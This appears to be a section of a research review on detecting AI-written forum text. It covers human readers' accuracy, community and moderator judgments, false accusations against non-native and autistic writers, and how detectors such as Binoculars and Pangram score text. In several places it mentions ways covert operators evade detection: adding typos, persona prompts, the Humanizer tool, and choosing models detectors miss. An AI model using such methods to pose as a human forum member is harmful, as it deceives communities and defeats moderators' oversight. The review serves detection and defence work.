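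Correct spelling and grammar help readers identify a model only if its operator leaves the default style alone. Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, gave Czech speakers pairs of passages, one by a person and one by GPT-4o. Among participants who got no feedback on their answers, those who believed that AI writes grammatically did better than those who didn't. But adding typos takes little work, as the instructions in the fake-review study show. Flawless spelling is also a poor reason to accuse anyone, since careful writers and people who use a spellchecker produce it too.

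Formality has a similar weakness as a cue. The Czech participants expected a model's prose to be static and prepared, like an official document. This helped them when GPT-4o's passage was stiffer than the human one beside it, but misled them when the human passage was stiffer. They also tended to assume that the more readable passage was human, which often led them to the wrong answer because they found the AI passage easier to read about 70% of the time.

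Readers were suspicious of praise in reviews. Meng and colleagues found that as star ratings rose, readers caught more of the fake reviews (a correlation of 0.75 between rating and accuracy) but also wrongly flagged more of the real ones (a correlation of −0.72). Distrusting praise thus shifted suspicion from negative reviews to positive ones without making readers better at telling who wrote them. Readers with this habit would easily miss a covert account that criticizes a competitor's product.

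The schoolchildren increasingly relied on gaps in the doubles' knowledge rather than on wording. They asked for the colour of the wall or a player's full last name, which the doubles had not been given. One student asked how many people were in the chat, and the double counted all six players, including the AI ones. The share of messages that exploited these gaps rose from 3.0% on the first day to 15.4% on the second.

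A more fluent model is no better at answering questions like these, but they work only if the questioner knows something that the model can't guess or look up. Strangers on Reddit share little such knowledge, although members of a subreddit for one town or workplace might share more. The suspect also has to reply, and the Zurich accounts almost never posted twice in the same thread. Schumacher and colleagues cite an experiment in which even friends and family failed 44% of the time to identify a model imitating someone they knew.

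### Experience and training

Most of these studies did not find that people who use chatbots every day are better at recognizing chatbot writing. How often the Czech participants used AI had no measurable effect on their accuracy, and familiarity with language models did not help the review readers. Zhao and colleagues found a benefit only against GPT-5, and only when they asked people to pick the AI answer rather than the human one.

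By contrast, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer found in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks...* (2025) that people who often used language models for writing were very good at recognizing AI-generated text without any training. They hired people to label 300 English non-fiction articles as human-written or AI-generated. The AI articles came from GPT-4o, Claude and o1. The majority vote of five frequent users was wrong on only one article, even though the researchers had disguised some of the AI text by paraphrasing it.

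The kind of experience may explain part of the contrast. Russell and colleagues selected people who used models for writing, whereas participants in the larger studies reported their use of models, or familiarity with them, in general. Someone who asks a chatbot for facts may pay little attention to its style. The Russell study also shows that very good readers exist, but it included too few of them to show how common they are on a forum.

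Text length probably matters too. Suppose a reader can correctly classify 60% of 50-word passages. If each passage in a longer text supplied independent evidence and the reader combined it perfectly, they would be right about 79% of the time on 500 words and 87% on 1,000. A reader who seems expert at judging articles could therefore do barely better than chance on the short comments typical of Reddit.

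Real passages by one author aren't independent, so this calculation exaggerates the benefit of length. Ordinary readers also seem to make poor use of extra text. Bouleimen and colleagues showed people excerpts of between one and 16 comments and found no overall effect of length, though people did better with eight comments than with one. With 16 they were close to chance, perhaps because they lost concentration. The readers in Russell's study probably used the extra text better. They looked for typical AI vocabulary, but also considered how formal, original and clear an article was. A short comment may contain none of that vocabulary and no argument to judge for originality.

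Training can help, at least with the kind of text readers train on. Milička and colleagues had 254 participants each judge 17 pairs of passages, which were about 100 words long. Participants were randomly assigned either to learn after each pair whether they had chosen correctly or to see their results only at the end. Accuracy was 65.1% with immediate feedback and 55.4% without it. In the immediate-feedback group, the odds of a correct answer rose by about 5% with each pair, while the other group did not improve.

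Feedback also affected how well confidence predicted accuracy. Both groups were about equally confident on average, but people without feedback made the most mistakes when they felt surest, and at the highest level of confidence they did worse than chance. People with feedback were right more often when they felt sure. The review readers, who also got no feedback, rated their confidence at 67 on average but scored 50.8%, and their confidence was unrelated to their accuracy. Forum members seldom learn whether an accusation was correct, so their situation resembles that of the groups without feedback. If the same pattern holds there, moderators have no reason to trust an accusation more because the member making it is certain.

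It is unclear how far the skill that the Czech participants learned would transfer. All the AI passages they read came from one version of GPT-4o, given one prompt and set to always choose the most likely next word, which tends to make text repetitive. In the sample pair the researchers reproduce, the AI passage lists one thing after another that a mushroom expert loves about mushrooms. Learning to notice this repetition would help little against a different model or a more careful operator.

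Professional expertise has the same limits. Milička and colleagues describe a study in which experienced teachers did slightly better than novices on well-written student essays, but could not correctly classify the weak ones. The researchers thought the teachers didn't expect a model to write badly on request, but a covert operator on a forum has a strong reason to ask for bad writing.

### Human accuracy as models improve

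Human accuracy shows no steady decline across studies, because the tasks and prompts differ as much as the models do. The table lists the results in order of model release. Where people chose between two texts or partners, chance is 50%.

| Model (year of release) | Study | What people judged | Chance | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, Claude 2, Llama 2 (2023) | *LLMs Among Us* | Accounts on a private server | about 50% | 42% |
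| Llama 3 70B (2024) | Bouleimen and colleagues | Pairs of Reddit threads | 50% | 56% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | Bouleimen and colleagues | Pairs of Reddit threads | 50% | 66% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | Milička and colleagues | Pairs of Czech passages | 50% | 55% without feedback, 65% with it |
| GPT-4o-mini (2024) | Schumacher and colleagues | Players in a live chat | about 60% | 79%, then 87% |
| o1 (2024) | Meng and colleagues | Single product reviews | 50% | 51% |

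Turing tests provide somewhat clearer evidence. *Who are you?* (2026) summarizes the main results. In a game with more than 1.5 million players, people chatted for two minutes with a person or a model and identified their partner correctly 68% of the time, but only 60% when the partner was a model. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen then tested GPT-4 with a range of prompts. With the best prompt, judges took it for a person in 49.7% of games, compared with 66% for real people.

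A later test by Jones and Bergen, released in 2025 and published in a journal in 2026, had a stricter design. Each judge spent five minutes talking to a person and a model side by side, then decided which was the person. If judges couldn't tell the two apart, they would choose the model half the time. They chose GPT-4.5 in 73% of games when it was told to play a particular character, so they identified the real person only 27% of the time. People can't score that far below chance by guessing, so the judges must have noticed a difference and taken it as a sign that the model was human, as the readers of the AI-written profiles had done in 2023.

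Much of that success came from the instructions, which told the model to play an introverted, nerdy college student steeped in internet culture. Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Turing Bench*, reanalyzed 557 of the longer pairs of conversations from this test. Judges were right 68.5% of the time against models without a persona and 39.9% against models with one. Part of the gap may reflect which systems were in each group, because only GPT-4.5 and Llama 3.1 405B had persona versions, while the group without personas included ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s. But the Mastodon study also found that the choice of persona mattered much more than the choice of model. Someone running a covert model on a forum may therefore gain more from a better prompt than from a newer model.

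The best evidence on how detection changes across model generations comes from Zhao and colleagues, who tested GPT-4 and GPT-5 with the same design. They report a sensitivity score on which zero means chance. When people had to pick the AI answer, the score fell from 1.36 with GPT-4 to 0.77 with GPT-5. When they had to pick the human answer, it fell from 1.10 to 0.27. For an unbiased judge, these scores correspond to a drop from roughly 75–83% correct to 65–71% when picking the AI answer, and from 71–78% to 55–58% when picking the human one. The ranges reflect different conventions for converting the scores. People did clearly worse with GPT-5 but stayed above chance with both models. However, the task was to explain a story, and neither model was posing as a forum member with opinions and a past.

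Two other tests used settings closer to a conversation. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that a model passed a side-by-side Turing test in Finnish. The experiment used OpenAI models in May 2026, and 66 people registered, most of whom used language models at least monthly. This is some evidence that using a less common language doesn't protect a community. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) put 17 people and 19 models into group discussions where everyone judged everyone else. People still sometimes mistook models for humans, but the group was too small to show a trend.

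GPT-5, released in August 2025, is the newest model that these studies compare directly with an earlier one. By mid-2026, Hager and colleagues were using GPT-5.5 to judge conversations, and developers have released stronger models since. A single drop in detection from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is too little evidence to predict how well people would detect these newer models. A more capable model also doesn't necessarily sound more like a forum member. In the Reddit experiment, people found GPT-4o easier to spot than Llama 3 70B, and the researchers suspect the reason was GPT-4o's polish as a commercial assistant.

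## How communities pool suspicion, and who is wrongly accused

Forum members rarely have to judge an account alone. One person reports a comment, another replies that they had wondered about the same user, and a moderator reads both. Pooling suspicions this way can make a group fairly good at judging accounts even when each member is weak at it, but only under conditions that forums often don't meet.

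### Why a group can beat its members

Suppose that five readers each have a 61% chance of being right about an item, which is how often people picked the human thread in the Reddit experiment by Bouleimen and colleagues. If they judge independently, their majority is right whenever three, four or five of them are. The chance of that is

10 × 0.61³ × 0.39² + 5 × 0.61⁴ × 0.39 + 0.61⁵ ≈ 0.70

so the majority is right about 70% of the time. With 25 readers the figure rises to about 87%, and with 101 to about 99%. Individual mistakes scatter and largely cancel out, while the readers' slight tendency towards the right answer adds up.

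A little copying erases this advantage. If two of the five readers repeat what the first one said, those three votes always form a majority, and the group is right 61% of the time, no better than one person. Copying is easy on a forum, where comments are public and appear one after another.

A shared misleading cue does subtler damage. Imagine that readers' usual cues work on four-fifths of items, where each reader is right 70% of the time. On the remaining fifth the cues mislead, perhaps because a human author writes very formally, and each reader is right only 25% of the time. A single reader's average accuracy is then 61%. A majority of five is right about 84% of the time on the ordinary items but only 10% on the misleading ones. Adding readers can't raise overall accuracy above 80%, because a large group gets nearly every misleading item wrong. Someone who naturally writes like a chatbot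 is therefore more likely to be wrongly accused by a majority vote than by a single reader.

### A year of verdicts on r/RealOrAI

The best evidence on how a real community pools suspicion comes from pictures. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May — For Now* (Elmas, 2026) studies r/RealOrAI, a subreddit where members post images, videos and a few audio clips and argue about whether they are genuine. The analysis runs from May 2025, when the subreddit introduced a bot to keep score, to April 2026.

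Members mark each post as either a request for help or a challenge whose answer they already know. The bot asks challengers for the answer by private message, and the rules forbid anyone from revealing it in the thread. After 12 hours, the bot publishes a score between 0 and 1 for how strongly the comments lean towards AI, and the answer if the challenger has supplied it. Commenters can therefore read each other's arguments before they give a verdict, but they can't see the answer or the score.

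Challengers supplied an answer for only 329 of 898 posts, and 285 of those also had enough comments for a score. These labels come from the challengers themselves, so a challenger who wrongly believed a picture was real would have supplied a wrong label. They are still much better than any labels available for ordinary forum comments.

The community was right on 72.3% of the 285 posts. Calling every post real would have scored 58%. The community caught 95 of the 119 AI posts, a recall of 80%, but it also called 55 of the 166 real posts AI, a false positive rate of 33%. More than a third of its accusations were therefore wrong, even though AI posts made up 42% of the test. With the same error rates on a forum where 2% of posts are AI-generated, about 95% of accusations would be wrong.

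The odds that members would call a real item AI also rose by about 16% a month (p = 0.007). Members seemed to get better at identifying AI items too, although that trend could be due to chance (p = 0.056). The paper's test found no significant decline in accuracy, although its introduction mentions one. Members seem to have become more willing to call items AI without getting much better or worse at telling them from real ones. More realistic image generators or a change in what people posted could also have contributed.

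Individual comments that gave a reason were right 66% of the time, and a simple majority of the reasoned comments on each post did no better (64%). On the 20 posts with exactly three such comments, the majority was right only nine times, whereas the majority of three independent readers with 66% accuracy should be right about 73% of the time. Nine of the 11 mistakes were real items that the majority called AI, which is what a shared bias would produce. On the 27 posts with four or more reasoned comments, the majority was right 85% of the time. Elmas suggests this is a sign that pooling works once enough people give reasons, but items with obvious flaws may also attract more comments.

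The score, which draws on the whole thread, did better than the reasoned comments alone, perhaps partly because a single member sometimes finds decisive evidence. About 70% of reasoned comments pointed to something visible or audible, such as a hand or a shadow. Only 3.9% traced the item to its source, for instance with a reverse image search. From February 2026 the bot also briefly summarized the arguments in each thread, and 20.6% of these summaries mentioned tracing.

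Elmas sees this increase as a filter that brings reliable evidence to the surface. Some of the increase may occur simply because a summary covers many comments. If each comment has a 3.9% chance of naming a source, a thread of six has a 21% chance of containing at least one that does. Still, one person who finds the original photograph can settle a question that many opinions about the lighting can't. Tracing also tended to clear genuine items, since only 32% of the comments that used it concluded that the item was AI, compared with 53% of all reasoned comments. Elmas warns that a confident but mistaken claim about the source can sway a thread just as easily.

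This evidence concerns images and video, so the 72.3% figure doesn't measure how often a community would recognize a covert account that posts text. A model's comment has no visual errors such as extra fingers, and there is usually no original to find because the model wrote the comment for that thread. The nearest equivalents to tracing are to check whether a cited study exists or whether the account told a different life story earlier. Members of r/RealOrAI also know that they are being tested, like the participants in staged experiments. The weaknesses are more likely to carry over to text than the accuracy is. People who discuss text in public can copy each other and share misleading cues just as easily, and they too may grow more suspicious as they hear more about AI.

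### How moderators handle a suspicion

Most subreddits have no scoring bot, so volunteer moderators decide whether a post is AI-generated. For *There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing* (2023), Lloyd, Reagle and Naaman interviewed 15 moderators of subreddits that restrict AI content. The interviews took place in summer 2023, when models were much weaker, so the moderators' confidence that they can spot AI content themselves is probably out of date, even if their procedures aren't.

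A case usually starts with a report from a member or a match in automoderator, a programmable filter that scans new posts. The moderator then reads the text. Twelve of the 15 moderators looked for familiar phrases or patterns, and four compared the post with their community's usual style. Four relied on knowledge of the subject. A moderator of r/museum, for example, said that a 16th-century French painter nobody had heard of would make them suspicious. Six looked at the account itself, including its age, its past posts and sudden changes in writing style. A moderator of r/changemyview had noticed that suspicious posts often read very differently from the same user's replies to other people.

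Six moderators also pasted text into detection software, but they didn't trust it to decide. One tool flagged every poem that a moderator of r/WritingPrompts gave it. Moderators of r/changemyview treated the software as one of several checks and always tried to talk to the user. A moderator of r/explainlikeimfive said the team might watch an account for a while before banning it. When automated accounts flooded a subreddit, moderators asked Reddit's staff for help because the staff have better tools.

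This procedure sensibly combines different kinds of evidence, but it starts only when someone becomes suspicious. Two of the 15 interviewees moderated r/changemyview, whose team later missed the Zurich accounts. Reading is also slow. A moderator of r/AskHistorians, where answers are long, complained that people can post generated text in moments while moderators have to read all of it.

The interviews can't show how often the moderators were right. Lloyd and colleagues found that most were confident in their methods and unaware that those methods might be biased. A moderator of r/news was more doubtful and said "there has to be a lot that we're missing," which is quoted in the paper's title.

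A member who has lost a post or an account can appeal. But *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a study of social media platforms' policies, found that only two platforms, Reddit and X, described appeals when discussing AI content. Neither explained how it handles such cases. It isn't clear what an innocent member could offer as proof. Old drafts might help, but few people draft a Reddit comment, and a model can produce drafts too.

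### Wikipedia's cleanup volunteers

Wikipedia editors handle the same problem much more visibly because the site keeps a public record of every edit. English Wikipedia has an organized cleanup project and a rule for the speedy deletion of model-generated pages that no person has reviewed, according to *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* (2026). An editor who suspects a page can also add a tag that displays a warning banner and has room for a reason.

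In *Contextuality and Contradictions*, Morgenstern, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026) collected every such tag from October 2024 to September 2026. There were 11,882 tags on 11,780 pages, so hardly any page received more than one. Although 797 editors placed tags, the three most active placed about 70% of them. Most tags therefore record the opinion of a single editor, often one of those three, so the "wisdom of crowds" argument doesn't apply to them.

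The stated reasons for tags have become shorter. In January and February 2026, 63–78% of tags came with an explanation of at least four words. In August and September, only 20–26% did. From July, more than half of the stated reasons cited the cleanup project's noticeboard, usually with a bare link. This may be efficient, because the noticeboard can hold a careful review of everything an account has written. But an editor who sees only the link can't tell whether ten people checked the page or one did and nine deferred.

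Wikipedia editors interviewed for *LLMs in Wikipedia* (2025) described a community that accepts AI-assisted work from experienced editors but rejects it from newcomers. This is partly because experienced editors know how to make a model's text meet Wikipedia's standards, so others are less likely to notice it. One interviewee said that editors quickly remove most poorly written AI text, but this is not evidence about well-written AI text, which they may never have identified.

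A public essay by Wikipedia's volunteers, *Signs of AI writing*, lists what they look for. A tool called Humanizer turns the essay into a list of patterns to remove from a text, and Morgenstern and colleagues report that it had more than 63,400 stars (users' bookmarks) on the code-sharing site GitHub in November 2026. Covert operators can run every comment through such a tool, while honest members who like the listed constructions have no reason to. As more operators adopt it, a growing share of the people flagged using the list will be innocent.

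### Who gets accused

People's reasons for calling a text AI-written often contradict each other. Morgenstern and colleagues also surveyed high school students and undergraduates in Vermont, collecting 74 responses. More than 90% felt they could at least sometimes tell when a model had written something. The signs they cited included both flowery and plain vocabulary, long and short sentences, and the presence and absence of mistakes. The students associated AI with neutrality and a lack of feeling, while Wikipedia's editors complained of enthusiasm and promotional language.

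The researchers' explanation is that people react to writing that doesn't suit its setting. For example, it seems odd when a friend refuses to take sides or an encyclopedia article is effusive. This seems right, and it is a problem for forums because newcomers who haven't learned the local tone will attract suspicion, while an operator can train a model on a community's own comments, as the Zurich team did for one of its conditions.

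Some accusations are demonstrably false. Dibia (2026), in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, examined 863 one- to three-star reviews of Amazon bestsellers and classed 38 as suspecting that AI wrote the book. Two of those 38 reviews were of books published in 2018 and 2019, before ChatGPT existed. Suspicion also varied with the book's subject. Among reviewers who strongly complained that a book was shallow, 13.0% also blamed AI when the book was about AI, compared with 4.4% when it was about gardening, history or self-help. Books about AI may contain more model-written text, but the topic may also make readers more likely to suspect it.

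The best-known evidence of bias against a particular group concerns people who write in a second language, and it comes from detection software rather than human readers. In 2023, Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 essays that Chinese students had written for the TOEFL, an English proficiency test, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. The detectors flagged an average of 61.3% of the TOEFL essays and 5.1% of the American ones. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) explains that the TOEFL essays flagged by all seven detectors had especially predictable wording, which a limited vocabulary tends to produce and which detectors may treat as a sign of machine writing. When the researchers had ChatGPT improve the TOEFL essays' word choices, the detectors flagged fewer of them.

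Later results partly contradict this. Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026), in *Different Time, Different Language*, tested three kinds of detector on Czech essays and found no systematic bias against non-native writers. Those writers' wording was less predictable than native speakers', probably because they made more grammatical errors. On the original English essays, a newer commercial detector, Plagramme, flagged 23.1% of the TOEFL essays and none of the American ones. That is much better than the 2023 average, but the researchers had picked Plagramme because it performed well, so it is fairer to compare it with the best of the 2023 detectors, which flagged 48%. A gap of 23 percentage points is still a serious problem for moderators of international forums.

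The risk of a false accusation depends heavily on which detector a moderator uses. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 publicly available detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native speakers had written before ChatGPT. One detector wrongly flagged all of them and another almost none. Professional editing by a native speaker raised Fast-DetectGPT's false positive rate from 25.2% to 31.6% but lowered MAGE's from 16.7% to 7.6%, so advice to "write more like a native speaker" wouldn't reliably protect anyone. The study had no comparison group of native writers, so it can't show bias against non-native ones.

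Autistic people have reported similar accusations, including a professor whose emails someone took for AI output. *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated* (Chambers and Kelley, 2026) tested an AI detector on about 60,000 Reddit posts, some from subreddits for autistic people and some from general ones. The detector flagged 1.9% of posts in the first group and 1.5% in the second. After adjustment for length and several features of style, the odds of a flag were 25% higher for the likely-autistic group. They were 50% higher in a second test, which cut every post to 300 words.

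The sample was large and the difference is real, but it amounts to only four or five extra flags per 1,000 posts. The researchers inferred autism from where people posted, and some posts were recent enough for a model to have written them. They used a detector that OpenAI released in 2019 to recognize GPT-2, a much older model, so the study provides little evidence about current software and none about human readers. The two groups' wording was almost equally predictable, so predictability doesn't explain the difference.

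There is less evidence on whether human readers are biased against these groups. Lloyd and colleagues warn that moderators' methods could disadvantage newcomers, non-native speakers and minorities, but they didn't measure this. One reviewer in Dibia's sample described a book as "either AI slop, poorly edited, or English is not the writer's first language," which shows how readers can confuse AI text with a non-native speaker's writing. Chambers and Kelley cite a 2023 survey in which 10% of American teenagers said they had been falsely accused of using AI for schoolwork. Black teenagers reported this twice as often as white and Latino teenagers. Some of the teenagers may in fact have used AI, but that alone wouldn't explain the difference between groups.

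### What false accusations cost, and how corroboration helps

A false accusation harms an honest member more than a correct one harms an operator, who can easily replace a lost account. The member may lose years of history and no longer want to take part. *LLMs in Wikipedia* quotes an experienced Wikipedia editor who said that "being called out wrongly infuriated me."

Suspicion harms other members too. A moderator of a political subreddit told Lloyd and colleagues that the mere possibility of AI text leads people to accuse each other, which the moderator considered uncivil. *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* (2026) cites earlier research finding that suspicion can lower trust between people whether or not anyone has used a model.

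An accusation can also be a way to win an argument. The Vermont students read a short exchange about ghosting (cutting someone off without explanation) in which one person answers a nuanced reply with "this feels very chatgpt". Some students thought the speaker wanted to dismiss the other person's view or end the discussion, rather than make a claim about who wrote the reply. This gives debating forums a good reason to keep accusations out of threads, as r/changemyview's rule does.

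Moderators can reduce false accusations by waiting for corroboration. Suppose that one kind of evidence catches 60% of AI-written items and wrongly flags 10% of human ones. If 2% of items are AI-written, only 11% of flags are correct. If moderators act only when two independent kinds of evidence agree, each with those error rates, they wrongly flag 1% of human items, and 42% of flags are correct. Requiring three kinds raises that to about 82%. However, the share of AI-written items caught falls from 60% to 36% with two kinds of evidence and 22% with three. A forum that bans people on this evidence should probably accept missing more AI-written items, but a forum that only uses it to choose which accounts to examine more closely need not.

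The calculation assumes that people judge independently, which may not be true of several people who make the same complaint. Eight of the books in Dibia's sample drew AI accusations from at least two reviewers. Reviewers pointed to concrete evidence of how the book had been produced, such as an author who didn't seem to exist or AI-generated pictures, for only four of the eight. Four reviewers accused a computer security exam guide from an established publisher, but the accusations against exam guides rested on poor writing, style or bare assertion. Such guides are formulaic because they follow the exam syllabus, so all four reviewers may have reacted to that rather than to any sign of AI. Nobody established whether AI had written any of these books, so the study can't show how much more accurate suspicion is when several reviewers share it.

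Two forum members who both suspect an account because of its dashes have supplied roughly one piece of evidence, but a member who finds that the account has claimed two incompatible careers adds a second. Someone also has to bring these suspicions together. That was unlikely in the Zurich experiment, because the accounts' comments were scattered over many threads and a rule discouraged members from discussing their suspicions in public. Private reports to moderators could collect the suspicions without starting a quarrel, and members couldn't copy reports they can't see. Moderators would have to track the reports by account, since a single doubtful comment in each of ten threads seems insignificant on its own.

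## How automated text detectors work on forum comments

A text detector can score every comment on a forum, whereas readers and moderators look closely at a comment only after somebody has found it odd. Most detectors are either zero-shot detectors or trained classifiers. Zero-shot detectors measure how predictable a text is to an existing language model, and they need no examples of AI writing. Trained classifiers learn to distinguish human text from AI text using large collections of both.

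### Scoring how predictable a text is

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary and picks one, usually a likely one. People choose words to suit what they mean, so they use unlikely ones more often. A zero-shot detector runs the text through its own language model, the reference model, to calculate how probable each token was given the ones before it. Moderators rarely know which model an operator used, but the method can still work because language models learn from similar text and make similar predictions.

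Predictability alone is a poor test because it depends on the subject as well as the writer. *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild et al., 2024) gives the example of asking a chatbot for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. The answer combines words that rarely appear together, so a detector without access to the request would score it as unpredictable and label it human. A forum reply to a strange post will likewise contain strange words, whether a person or a model writes it. Two zero-shot detectors, Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars, try to correct for this by comparing the words in a text with what a model would be expected to choose in the same places.

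Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Fast-DetectGPT*, calculate their score as follows:

1. The reference model reads the text and gives a probability for every possible token at each position.
2. The detector adds up the logarithms of the probabilities of the tokens that the writer actually used. Call this total L.
3. From the same probabilities, it works out what the total would be on average if the model had chosen the token at each position (μ), and the standard deviation of that total (σ).
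4. The score is the difference between the two totals, in standard deviations:

d = (L − μ) / σ

A score near 0 means that the writer's words were about as probable as words randomly sampled from the model, and a high score means that they were consistently more probable. With the models of the time, human passages scored close to 0 and AI passages around 3. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of human texts, the detector caught 80% of ChatGPT texts.

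Binoculars uses two closely related reference models. It first measures the text's log-perplexity, which is how surprising the actual tokens are to one model on average. It then measures the log-cross-perplexity, which is how surprising one model's predictions are to the other at the same positions. The score is the ratio of the two:

B = log-perplexity / log-cross-perplexity

An unusual subject increases both numbers, so the ratio changes little, but a human writer's choices mostly increase the top number, which raises the ratio. Binoculars classifies a text as AI-written if the ratio is below 0.901. The capybara passage, which GPT-4 wrote, scored 0.73. In the 2024 tests, Binoculars detected over 90% of the news articles, stories and essays written by ChatGPT and wrongly flagged 0.01% of those written by humans.

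Both scores measure how much a text resembles a model's output, which is slightly different from whether a model wrote it. Emi and Spero (2024) point out in *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* that perplexity-based methods fail on human documents that models saw in training, such as the Declaration of Independence. A forum member who pastes in a famous speech or a widely copied joke could cause the same error.

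### Learning from labelled examples

A trained classifier is a neural network that developers adjust until it gives AI text high scores and human text low ones. Emi and Spero describe how they built Pangram's:

1. They gathered about 28 million human documents from 2021 or earlier.
2. For some of these, they had language models write a counterpart with closely matching content. This keeps the classifier from learning that certain subjects are a sign of AI.
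3. They trained a first version on the human texts and their counterparts.
4. They ran that version over the large pool of human documents and collected the ones that it wrongly flagged.
5. They added these mistakes and new AI counterparts to the training data, then trained the classifier again.

The last two steps matter because most examples are so easy that the network soon stops learning from them. The company also reduces false positives by concentrating on the network's mistakes.

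Trained classifiers are more likely to make mistakes on kinds of text they haven't seen. Emi and Spero trained a classifier without any email, then tested it on emails from Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. It wrongly flagged 0.8% of them. After they added Enron emails to the training data, it made no errors on 1,000 others. Their benchmark includes some Reddit text, from communities such as r/WritingPrompts and r/AskHistorians, but a forum with its own slang could still be as unfamiliar to the classifier as email was, and its moderators would have no easy way to know.

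GPTZero, another commercial detector, is harder to categorize. Epoch AI, a research group that tested it, says it relies on how predictable the words are and how much that predictability varies through the text. Bao and colleagues call it a trained classifier. Both descriptions can be right, because a classifier can use predictability as an input.

Asking an ordinary chatbot whether a text is AI-written is not a good substitute for either kind of detector. Meng and colleagues gave general-purpose language models the product reviews that their human participants couldn't tell apart, and the models did no better. The models tended to classify reviews as real and relied on superficial features such as length.

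### How a score becomes a verdict

A detector gives each text a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which (or, for Binoculars, below which) a text counts as AI-written. A stricter threshold produces fewer false accusations but misses more AI text. The company that sells the detector usually sets the threshold, and a moderator who pastes a comment into its website sees only the resulting label. Users who connect their own software to the detector can often get the score and set a different threshold.

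A forum following Jabarian and Imas's recommendation would first decide on the highest false positive rate it will accept, which they call a policy cap, and then adjust the detector's threshold until the rate on human text stays below that cap. They tested three commercial detectors this way. With a cap of 0.5%, Pangram missed at most 0.4% of AI passages, and Originality.ai missed between 1% and 23%, depending on the model that had written them. GPTZero missed every AI passage at that cap because it gave about 14 of the 1,992 human passages its top score, the same score it gave most AI passages, so any threshold that excluded those 14 also excluded all the AI passages. With a cap of 1%, GPTZero missed at most 3%.

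A forum can estimate a detector's false positive rate by running it on the forum's own comments from before ChatGPT, but it would need a lot of them. If the detector flags none of 3,000 old comments, the forum can be about 95% confident that the false positive rate on such comments is below 0.1%. Writing habits also change, but perhaps not enough to matter much. In the Reddit communities that Ibrahim and Zaki studied, the average Fast-DetectGPT score of comments fell by at most 0.14 between 2021–22 and 2024–25. The standard deviation among human comments was about 1, so a shift of that size would lower a 1% false positive rate to about 0.7%.

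Price may be a bigger obstacle for volunteers. In 2025, Pangram charged about $0.0038 to check a text the length of a typical Amazon review, and GPTZero charged two and a half times as much. During the Zurich experiment, r/changemyview received 7,000 posts a day. Checking that many texts of this length every day would cost nearly $10,000 a year with Pangram.

### Accuracy in independent tests

Two independent tests compared the same three commercial detectors. Jabarian and Imas used passages people wrote before 2020 and matching passages by GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Epoch AI tested the June 2026 versions of the detectors on 495 human passages and on text by Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each cell in the table gives the false positive rate, then the share of AI text the detector missed. Ranges show how that share varied between models.

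| Test | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas: Amazon reviews, about 80 words | 0.5% / 0–0.5% | 2.4% / 0.5–5% | 1.7% / 0–1.6% |
| Jabarian and Imas: Amazon reviews under 50 words | 1.9% / 0–1.5% | 3.0% / 1.5–13% | rejected some texts |
| Epoch AI: blogs, fiction and science, about 500 words | 0% / 0% | 0% / 1% | 4% / 0% |
| Epoch AI: the same, with the model imitating an author | 0% / 10% | 0% / 11% | 4% / 18% |

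The detectors did far better than the human readers in the experiments described earlier. But neither test used forum comments, and the 2025 figures in the table somewhat overstate the accuracy a moderator could expect, because Jabarian and Imas used the correct answers to choose the best threshold for each detector and type of text. Pangram's best threshold was below 0.01 for Amazon reviews and 1.0 for novels, and a moderator could not have known these values in advance.

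They also report results for fixed thresholds, which are closer to what a user would experience. At 0.5, Pangram wrongly flagged no human passages and missed between 1.3% and 2.7% of the AI ones, so it hardly depended on the fitted thresholds. Originality.ai depended on them much more. It wrongly flagged only 0.1% of human passages but missed 37% of passages by Claude Opus 4, whereas with fitted thresholds it never missed more than 5% for any model and type of text. Half of the passages in this calculation were extracts from old novels, averaging nearly 1,000 words, so even these figures may not apply to forum comments.

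The AI text in the 2025 test was also fairly easy to recognize. The prompt gave the model a topic and a length and asked for clear, human-like writing. One of the published examples of a short AI passage is a refusal in which Claude Sonnet 4 declines to write the joke, which a covert operator would never post.

A detector with a zero in the table could still wrongly flag up to about 0.6% of human passages, because the test included only 495 of them. If 2% of a forum's comments were AI-written and the detector caught them all, 77% of its flags would be correct at a false positive rate of 0.6%, compared with more than 99% at the rate of one in 10,000 that Pangram claims. Epoch AI's test is too small to distinguish between these two rates, and its passages are not fully independent, because five came from each author.

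### One model's comments and another's

Ibrahim and Zaki's September 2026 study is the closest of these tests to a real forum. They took 300 Reddit posts from before ChatGPT and had four models write a new post from each title and a comment in reply to each original post. They compared the detectors' scores for these texts with their scores for real posts and comments from the same period. The table reports the AUROC. This is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen AI text a more machine-like score than a randomly chosen human one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

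| Model | Posts, Fast-DetectGPT | Posts, Binoculars | Comments, Fast-DetectGPT | Comments, Binoculars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.70 |

The detector Binoculars separates GPT-4o's comments from human ones well, but GLM-5.2's rather poorly. A forum that tested it only on GPT-4o would greatly overestimate how well it works, and an operator could avoid most detection by using a model like GLM-5.2.

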